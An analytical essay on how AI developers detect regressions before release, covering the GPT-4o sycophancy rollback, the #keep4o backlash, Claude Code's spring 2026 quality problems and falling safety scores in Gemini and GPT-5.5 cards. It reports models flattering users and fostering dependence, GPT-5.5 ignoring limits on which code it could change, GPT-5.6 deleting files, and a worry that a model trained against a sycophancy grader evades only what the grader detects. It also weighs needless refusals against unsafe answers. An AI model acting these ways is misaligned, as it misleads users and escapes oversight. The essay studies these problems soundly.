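OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of after a week. But users of HH were also more likely to return daily, and people may return often because they have come to depend on a chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a study OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their problems may have led to the heavy use rather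 than resulted from it, but either way, frequent use is weak evidence that a model is good for someone.

It is also unclear whether most users disliked HH. The complaints came from people who posted in public, and Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said that some users had enjoyed the update's outgoing personality, especially for brainstorming. HH may have been an improvement if judged by user approval alone, but it fell short of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and discourages sycophancy. Checking a model against the Model Spec requires a test in which someone other than the user grades the answers. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process.

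An A/B test can detect sycophancy if the team measures it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. With HH, the lack of a suitable measure was more of a problem than the live trial itself.

### Letting testers stop a launch

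After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

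Such a rule could block good models because testers feel uneasy about them. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we can only guess how large this risk is. For example, if 10 of every 100 candidate models have a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, they would object to 8 faulty models and 18 sound ones. About two-thirds of the blocks would then be mistakes, even though the testers judged 80% of the models correctly.

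On these assumptions, the rule is still worthwhile if releasing a faulty model does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as delaying a sound one (18 divided by 8). OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so testers who wrongly objected to 20% of sound models would delay roughly one sound update a year. A faulty update could reach the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. The rule is harder to justify if every objection leads to months of argument, or if the delayed sound model would have fixed something urgent.

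A team can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to an objection with a test for the problem it raises. With HH, OpenAI could have written prompts that invite flattery, such as bad business plans and false beliefs, and graded the answers before deciding. It would have needed to set a limit on acceptable sycophancy as well as compare HH with GG, because if a team compares each update only with the one before, a fault can grow a little each time without any single change looking bad.

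The developer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin but welcomed the second. Willison (2025) called the new precautions sensible and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, was less reassured. He argued that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because it was clumsy, and that a future model would flatter more skilfully. If he is right, testers will miss the cases that matter most, so their approval will be weaker evidence than their objections.

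Jang's comments raise another difficulty, that testers may object to a style many users like. She expected OpenAI to offer a choice of personalities instead of a single tone. That would work for emoji and enthusiasm, about which people can reasonably disagree, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that encourages delusions.

Commercial pressure can also weaken the rule. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Staff who wanted to hold back a popular model would therefore have been arguing against a company target, though this doesn't show that OpenAI overruled its testers again.

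### Sycophancy tests in later releases

By August 2025, OpenAI had a sycophancy test. On prompts resembling real conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145, where lower is better. But OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the training and the test relied on similar grading, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the grader detects. The same concern applies to HH, because OpenAI used user feedback both to train it and to judge it.

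Later documents give more space to a related problem, emotional reliance, which is unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI created new sets of test cases on emotional reliance and mental health for an update to ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025. The card for the August 2026 update also includes a test of emotional reliance, in which a simulated user talks to the model at length. It has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally. OpenAI released that update despite a significant fall in an offline self-harm score, noting that undesirable answers had not increased in online experiments. It again gave a good online result more weight than a warning, but this time the online experiments had measured the bad behaviour directly rather than whether users were pleased.

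OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even internal use of the model and a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. Launch-blocking tests had thus expanded from misuse by malicious people, the focus in May 2025, to include the model's own behavior. Outsiders can't easily tell how often testers' unease alone has stopped a release, since companies have little reason to announce models they held back.

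OpenAI has also found a way to look for faults that nobody has written a test for, which it explains in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take real conversations with an existing model, remove the model's last answer, and have the candidate model write a new one. An automated system then searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour and estimates how common the known kinds will be.

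*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares predictions from simulated deployment with what happened after release. Across several GPT-5-series releases, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7. The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was an estimate 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far a team can rely on it for now.

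A simulation like this might have caught HH's flattery, which was common and appeared in ordinary conversations, but only if the grader treated flattery as a fault. The method tests only one new answer per conversation, so it may be worse at finding dependence that develops over weeks.

### What GPT-5 improved and what users lost

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. An "autoswitcher" replaced the model menu and chose a version of GPT-5 for each request. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, Altman maintained that the new model was built to be better than GPT-4o in every respect.

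In OpenAI's tests on prompts typical of ChatGPT, answers from the main GPT-5 model were 44% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a major factual error. The model's sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's, but it did worse on a few tests of disallowed content. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems.

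Many users objected anyway. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. One person wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described it as part of the user's work. Some users had built prompts and routines around its answers, and found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable for the same tasks.

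Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. She concludes that people protested partly because OpenAI had forced the change on them. That is plausible, but part of the difference is to be expected, because people who write about losing a choice are already close to writing about their right to choose.

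A larger study covers the whole dispute. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. In 22,879 posts, the writer gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
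| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public interest or ethics | 25.2% |
| Help with particular tasks, or a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Neither study shows what share of ChatGPT's users lost something they valued, because people who used the hashtag mostly wanted GPT-4o back and a few of them posted a lot. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The studies are better evidence of what users lost. Most of the reasons in the table concern things that tests of mathematics, coding or factual accuracy don't measure.

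Some early complaints may have been caused by a technical fault rather than by the new model itself. In a statement that Willison (2025) copied to his blog on August 8, Altman said the autoswitcher had broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Whether later models were colder is also in some dispute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, rejects in its title the claim that the later models had less empathy. It presents the protest mainly as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgment that the model had got worse.

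That explanation fits the people who wrote about losing a friend, but it fits less well for someone whose prompts stopped producing usable text. GPT-4o's style could also have suited some people better even if its successors were just as empathetic. OpenAI (2026) later said it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

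Altman had seemed a bit surprised by how attached people were to particular models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. On August 8, he said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide for how long. The following week, VentureBeat reported, GPT-4o returned to the standard menu for all paying users, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman called the abrupt removal a mistake and told reporters that OpenAI had learned a lesson about moving hundreds of millions of users to a new version in a single day, according to Fortune (2025).

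### Keeping the old model available

If both models remain available, a team doesn't have to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses for everyone. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the new model got 840 right but failed 50 that the old model had got right. Someone who knew which 50 could send them to the old model and the rest to the new one, and get 890 right. Few people know their own cases that well, but many can tell when a familiar task has stopped working.

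The developer also learns from users who stay on the old model. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improvements to personality, better support for creative work and more settings for tone. It cited those improvements on January 29, 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

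ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people. Free users couldn't select GPT-4o, so the share was higher among those who could. If one user in 20 paid, it would have been about 2% of them. Some of the others probably ended up using the default model without preferring it. Still, the figure shows that few people kept selecting GPT-4o once they had newer models, which OpenAI couldn't have learned from the number or intensity of posts.

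The removal was still controversial after the extra six months. A few days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Wu found more #keep4o posts around the final retirement than in August, when OpenAI first removed the model. One reason may be that two weeks' warning was short for people who had been promised plenty of notice. Another may be that the people who remained were the ones who cared most.

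OpenAI wrote that retiring old models lets it focus on the models most people use. Every model it keeps uses computing capacity and staff time, and needs separate testing whenever the surrounding product changes. Keeping GPT-4o also meant that people who chose it got a model OpenAI had measured as nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. Some may have chosen it for that reason.

Letting users choose between models therefore works better for regressions they notice than for ones they enjoy. A writer who finds that GPT-5 handles a prompt badly can go back to GPT-4o. Someone whose chatbot agrees with everything may see no problem, and will pick the flattering model for the same reason that users preferred HH in the A/B test. When users enjoy a fault, the developer has to decide whether the old model is safe enough to keep offering.

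Keeping an old model on the menu also doesn't guarantee that users will get the same answers as before. In late September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This limited the risk of keeping GPT-4o, but it meant that users could lose access to it in the conversations that many of its supporters valued most.

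Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can often choose a dated snapshot, a copy of a model that OpenAI does not update. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the retired models remain available through the interface. But as Wu points out, on February 17, 2026, OpenAI removed the version that tracked ChatGPT's own GPT-4o, and the newest snapshot dates from November 2024. Developers can therefore use only earlier versions of GPT-4o than the one ChatGPT users fought to keep.

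OpenAI automatically moves company and university accounts to its newest models, but lets them turn on selected older ones for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

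## Claude Code in spring 2026: changes that passed the tests

A dated snapshot keeps a model the same, but most people use models through a product, which the developer can change without changing the model. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. None of them altered the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* explains. The changes did not affect developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

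Along with each request, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, a record of the session so far and an effort setting that governs how long the model reasons before acting. Anthropic altered all three:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
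| Limit on the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### A trade-off that Anthropic misjudged

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks. It also avoided the very long waits and used less of each subscriber's allowance. Anthropic made medium effort the default on March 4 and explained the change in a dialog box.

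The tests had therefore detected the regression, and Anthropic decided the gain in speed was worth it. Before the reversal, Boris Cherny (bcherny), the head of Claude Code, defended medium effort on the programmers' forum Hacker News as a "sweet spot" for most users.

Whether he was right depends on how long a failed task takes to repair. Suppose medium effort saves 30 seconds per task, or 50 minutes over 100 tasks, but causes two more failures in those 100 tasks. If each repair takes five minutes, the user still saves 40 minutes, but if each takes two hours, the user loses more than three hours overall. One person in the same discussion hadn't noticed the new default and estimated losing perhaps a day of work to it.

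Users could return to high effort with one command. Anthropic added notices and a more visible selector, but most people stayed on medium. That is weak evidence that they preferred it, since people often keep a default and some didn't know it had changed. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision and called it the wrong trade-off.

The reversal may not have reached everyone at once. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a higher default effort on April 7 for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or a cloud platform, but does not mention the individual Pro and Max plans. Cherny had already proposed testing high effort for Team and Enterprise customers. Separate defaults might have been better from the start, because a company's engineers and a hobbyist can reasonably want different things. By April 23, the default was high for everyone, and higher still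 for Opus 4.7.

### The length limit

Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, engineers added a line to the system prompt. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a program) and at most 100 words in a final answer, "unless the task requires more detail". After several weeks of internal testing, the engineers found no regression in their chosen evaluations, and Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

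During the investigation, the engineers used a broader set of evaluations and ran ablations, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring what changed. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on April 20.

Ablation can find harm that a test of the complete prompt misses. If the length limit lowers the score by three points and other new lines raise it by three, the new prompt scores the same as the old one. Removing only the length limit would raise the score by three points.

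Removing lines one at a time works less well when lines overlap. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one may change little, because the other still applies. Anthropic wrote that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so this matters in practice. A team with a 40-line prompt needs 40 test runs to remove each line separately, but 780 to remove every pair. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that other instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after April 20.

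### Why the chosen tests found nothing

Anthropic did not name the evaluations it ran before shipping the limit, but a narrow set can miss this kind of harm in two ways. First, it may contain too few of the tasks on which the limit hurts performance. A model needs to explain little when it fixes a spelling mistake, but it may do better at tracing a fault through a dozen files if it can write out what it has found. Second, the tests may reward the change. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic warns that one-sided evaluations lead to one-sided optimisation, and mentions that concision was among the first things it tested in Claude Code. The limit would have looked like an improvement on a test of concision.

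A set can also contain the right tasks but too few of them, in which case finding no regressions mainly rules out large ones. Suppose the length limit breaks 5% of coding tasks and fixes 2%, for a net loss of three percentage points. A team that tries 100 tasks once with each prompt will see no loss about one time in six. It would need roughly 600 tasks to detect the loss four times out of five. The same Anthropic guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks when a product is new and most changes have large effects, then adding larger and harder sets as the effects get smaller.

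Running more evaluations raises the risk of a false alarm. Anthropic did not report how many evaluations it ran, how many tasks were in the one where scores fell, or whether the 3% drop was in percentage points. The drop is more credible because it appeared with two models. Acting on it also carried little risk, since removing the line unnecessarily would at worst have made some answers wordier. The same evidence would be a poor reason to withdraw a whole model.

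### A fault in sessions left idle

The bug involved no trade-off. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session record so that the model can use it in later steps. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty requests also bypassed a store of already processed text, which probably explains why some users exhausted their allowances unusually fast.

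The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic staff. Automated tests are unlikely to include an hour-long pause, and two unrelated experiments made the fault harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

### Why the complaints looked ordinary

Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. As a hypothetical example, suppose Claude Code normally gets 1,000 complaints a week, give or take 100. If a bug affects 5% of users and triples their complaints, the total rises to 1,100, which is still within the usual range. The increase is obvious among the affected users, but the team can't see it without knowing who they are.

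The affected groups also kept changing. Someone who switched back to high effort on March 5 and never left a session idle could have truthfully reported no problems until April 16. Someone else might have found the model careless in early March and forgetful in April. Anthropic released 14 versions of Claude Code between April 7 and April 18, some with dozens of changes, so the date of a complaint did little to narrow down its cause.

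Cherny asked one critic to submit reports of bad sessions so that his team could check whether there was a fault or the results were "within variance". He was right to want specific examples, but a single bad session can rarely show which it was, just as a single wrong answer can't establish a reliable regression.

Complaints are easier to sort when each one includes the relevant details. When users of OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, complained in autumn 2025, OpenAI expanded its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). With a similar record of effort settings and idle time, Anthropic could have compared complaints from resumed sessions with the rest.

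### How far to trust complaints

Claude Code's users were right that something had gone wrong, but their measurements and explanations were less reliable. Stella Laurenzo published the most detailed analysis, based on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. According to BlockPort's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* (2026), she estimated that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. None of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem can explain a fall that early, because the first took effect on March 4.

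bcherny replied that Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning, so saved transcripts no longer contained it and the analysis probably mistook hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also acknowledged that since February 9, Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to reason. His objection doesn't dispose of another of Laurenzo's figures, that the ratio of file reads to edits fell from 6.6 to 2.0, since file reads don't depend on visible reasoning. The kind of work in the sessions may have changed, or users may have noticed a decline that Anthropic's postmortem doesn't cover.

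Other evidence was weaker. In April, BridgeMind AI announced that hallucinations by Opus 4.6 had risen by 98%. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports that the two runs compared used tests of different sizes, and that results on the tasks they shared had barely changed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is no evidence that Claude Code declined in March. Nolan also reports that a team at another security firm measured a 47% drop in code quality. That would be far more serious, but it is hard to judge without knowing how the team combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks into one number.

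Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save computing capacity. Anthropic denied this, although it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort saves both computing and time, so the change alone doesn't establish the motive. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people start to notice a model's faults as they get used to it. That could add to complaints after any release, but it wouldn't explain a bug that engineers later reproduced and fixed.

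Complaints also follow releases in which developers find no serious fault. Willison (2025) reported a decline in quality that Anthropic had confirmed, but observed that such claims often turn out to be unfounded. OpenAI investigated Codex for a week and found several small problems but no single large one. The small problems included slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI also retested two months of prompt changes and concluded that they were not to blame.

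In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch describes a fault that OpenAI missed in a careful investigation. OpenAI had shipped the fault on October 1, 2025, a month before it published its findings. On January 8, 2026, johnzfitch reported the cause with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day.

The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how serious a problem is. In July 2026, a handful of reports led OpenAI to confirm that GPT-5.6 sometimes deleted users' files by mistake, usually when they ran it without safety restrictions, according to a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. A deleted file is easier to verify than an impression that a model has become lazy. Anthropic likewise credited the people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. Vague complaints can justify starting an investigation, but a team needs examples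 like these before it can conclude much.

### What the new safeguards would have caught

Anthropic promised a broad set of evaluations, run separately for each model, whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make the model less capable, it also promised a soak period, in which a change stays in limited use for a while before it goes further, and a gradual rollout, in which a small share of users gets the change first. These and its other main safeguards would have worked better against some of the spring's problems than others:

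| Safeguard | Lower effort | Reasoning bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad evaluations for each prompt change | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt lines restricted to the model they were written for | No | No | For older models |
| More staff using the public version | Perhaps | Probably | Unlikely |
| Soak period | Perhaps | Probably | Unlikely |
| Gradual rollout | Probably | Probably | Unlikely |

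Anthropic found the length limit's effect once it ran broader evaluations, which is a strong argument for running them. They would have helped less with the default effort setting, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort lowered quality but had misjudged how much users would mind. Restricting prompt lines to particular models would have protected people who stayed on Opus 4.6, who got an instruction intended for a wordier model.

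A soak period is useful only if people are likely to notice the problems that occur during it. The length limit had already gone through weeks of internal testing, and more weeks of the same evaluations would probably have changed nothing. A soak period would more likely have caught the reasoning bug, because people resume old sessions every day. But Anthropic's staff would have had to use the public version, without the experiments that obscured the bug. OpenAI moved its own employees to the public setup during the Codex investigation for similar reasons.

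With a gradual rollout, Anthropic could have given medium effort to 5% of users and compared their complaints with everyone else's. It might then have recognised the problem within days instead of about a month. The choice of measure would still have mattered, as it did with the GPT-4o update in April 2025, because speed and token use alone would have favoured medium effort. The reasoning bug should have shown up as a rise in usage per resumed session.

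The length limit would have been much harder to catch this way. If it lowered the success rate from 80% to 77%, Anthropic would need about 2,900 tasks in each group to detect the loss four times out of five. Claude Code handles far more tasks than that, but users seldom report whether the result was correct. Offline evaluation suits a small loss better because the team grades every answer.

Gradual rollouts can miss problems, as Anthropic found in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from August and September of that year in the systems that run Anthropic's models. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and a routine change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Engineers already released changes to small "canary" groups first, but their evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated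 mistakes. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. In 2026, it could quickly confirm that those systems were sound, but this time the faults were in Claude Code.

Anthropic's critics also wanted more warning. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought it deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one. Anthropic set up an account on X to explain product decisions, but that is less useful to a business than a version of the prompt it can test and keep, because the product's behaviour can change even if the business stays on the same model version.

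By July 2026, Claude Code had a separate system prompt for each model, and a designated employee had to approve any change to these prompts. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be completely confident that a prompt change had improved the product. "We don't have complete confidence," Cat Wu answered. She said the team was turning common complaints into tests, such as one that checks whether Claude stops after two of five parts to ask if it should continue. Wu also warned against instructions that are right 90% of the time, because the model receives them every time. In *Continuous evals in CI*, Anthropic now advises customers to rerun their evaluations whenever they switch models or rewrite a prompt, and to add new cases when the old ones no longer distinguish good versions from bad.

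## Released models whose safety scores fell

Anthropic shipped Claude Code's length limit because its tests had found no harm, but developers also release models when tests do find harm. Safety tests give the clearest examples because companies publish many of the results, in a document that OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card and Google calls a model card. The document describes a new model's training, known limits and safety test scores, usually next to the scores of the model it replaces.

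Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which critics saw as breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now includes a card for that model. The latest card listed is for Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 2026.

The developer chooses the tests, grades the answers and explains any bad results, so a card is more like a self-report than an inspection. Outsiders rarely see the prompts or answers, but without the cards they would know little about the regressions described here.

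### Gemini 2.5 Flash and "non-egregious" violations

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025 and the finished version in June. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares both with Gemini 2.0 Flash on automated tests of how often a model's answers violate Google's safety policies. The preview's violation rate was 4.1 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's on text prompts and 9.6 points higher on prompts with images. For the finished version, the increases over Gemini 2.0 Flash were larger, at 8.7 and 12.9 points.

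It had also become much more useful. It scored 33.5 points higher than 2.0 Flash on following instructions while remaining safe, and its score on GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 60.1% to 82.8%. A plus sign means an improvement on these measures. Google coloured improvements green and regressions red, but the colours are lost when someone copies the numbers. Google now states beside each safety figure in its recent Flash model cards whether higher or lower is better.

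Google published only the changes in violation rates, not the rates themselves. If 2.0 Flash broke the text policies in 1% of its answers, an 8.7-point increase would make violations almost ten times as common. If it broke them in 30%, the same increase would make violations about 1.3 times as common.

Google called the increases "non-egregious". The card has no formal definition of the term, but Google said staff had read the flagged answers to look for egregious or dangerous material. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives (acceptable answers that the automated grader had flagged) or real violations that were not egregious. The real violations mostly came from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

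The label therefore describes how bad the extra violations were, and the plus sign describes how many there were. Google did not publish how many of the flagged answers were false positives. False positives would explain part of the increase only if the new model had more of them than the old one, because a grader that wrongly flags 5% of both models' answers adds nothing to the difference between them. Such a rise is plausible, since a refusal is easy to grade as safe, while a model that writes the requested scene gives the grader more to misjudge. But writing the scene also gives the model more chances to break the policy.

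Reading flagged answers is a good way to rule out a large number of serious violations, but a weaker way to rule out a small number. If staff read 100 flagged answers and find nothing egregious, up to about 3% of such answers could still be egregious (at 95% confidence). Google also had evaluators from outside the development team test the model on prompts the developers never saw, and they found its safety similar to that of 2.0 Flash. An internal council used those results to decide on the release. The results support Google's decision better than the label does, though Google published no figures for them.

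OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and one part of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives more detail about severity. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue the same records of internal programming work, and an automated monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. The card says GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" in several categories. For example, it more often ignored limits on which code it could change, or started work when the user had only asked a question. But the rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4, so readers can see for themselves that the increase was in minor misconduct.

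### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

A model can avoid unsafe answers by refusing anything that looks risky, but it will then also refuse some harmless requests. Google wrote that its newer models were more likely to answer prompts that earlier ones may have been wrong to refuse. Some of the extra violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash may result from that change.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 sensitive requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. A cautious version answers 5 of the harmful requests and refuses 90 of the harmless ones. A more permissive version answers 15 and refuses 30. The permissive version gives 10 more unsafe answers and 60 fewer needless refusals, so it is better only if an unsafe answer does less than six times as much harm as a needless refusal. That may be true of a violent scene in a novel, but is not true of instructions for making a weapon. A developer therefore needs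 to judge the trade-off separately for each kind of harm.

Google has since added a measure of needless refusals to its model cards. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). In every column, a plus sign means a worse result.

| New model | Old model | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Needless refusals |
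|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash (finished) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | Not listed |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash's results fit a trade-off. It broke the policies less often, but it refused slightly more harmless requests and scored 3.31 points lower for the tone of its refusals. Google accepted the worse tone because it did not affect overall safety, and that decision seems reasonable.

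Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August 2026, is harder to explain this way, because text violations and needless refusals both increased. Google summarized the results by saying that the model "performs similarly" to 3.6 Flash. The changes are small and could be due to chance, but Google gives no margin of error. The better argument for releasing 3.7 Flash is how much it improved elsewhere. Its score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 48.6% to 65.3%.

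Google claimed that Gemini 3.1 Pro was safer overall, even though two of the three violation rates had risen. Increases of a tenth of a point are too small to matter much, and staff again read the flagged answers. Google also required the model to meet fixed thresholds for child safety before launch. Like a fixed limit on sycophancy, these thresholds guard against a series of small declines.

Readers can't check for such a series by adding up the rows of the table, because Google revises its tests between cards and warns against comparing their results. For example, text violations rose with 3.7 Flash by nearly as much as they fell with 3.6 Flash, but the two figures can't be combined to get the net change.

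### An extra safeguard for GPT-5.5 Instant

In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.3 Instant, since there was no 5.4 version. OpenAI reports the share of answers that do not break its policies, so higher is better, the reverse of Google's violation rates. Subtracting each score from 100% gives the share that failed:

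| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant failed | GPT-5.5 Instant failed | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 13.3% | 29.7% | Yes |
| Sexual content | 14.3% | 19.4% | Yes |
| Hate | 9.6% | 17.3% | No |
| Extremism | 0% | 5.7% | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5% | 19.0% | No |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.3% | 4.3% | No |

These rates are far higher than users would encounter, because OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly. According to its card, the larger GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the difficult prompts about harassment, but OpenAI estimated that only about 0.056% of the model's answers in ordinary conversations would be flagged as possible harassment. The table is useful for comparing the models but is little help in estimating how often either one fails in practice.

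OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor on everything except gore and sexual content. The company added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. Further protections restrict both sexual content and gore for people it believes may be under 18. OpenAI named no new safeguard against gore for adults, although the failure rate on gore had more than doubled.

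The safeguard would need to stop only about a quarter of the disallowed sexual answers to bring the failure rate back from 19.4% to 14.3%. A similar safeguard for gore would need to stop 55%. OpenAI ran its tests without such safeguards and published no score for the model with the new one, so we don't know whether users ended up better or worse protected than before.

Adding a filter is quicker than retraining, which might break something else. But a filter can block acceptable material, such as medical information, and people can look for ways around it. The same filter would also have made OpenAI's old model safer. The fair comparison for a release decision is therefore between the complete old and new products, including any filters.

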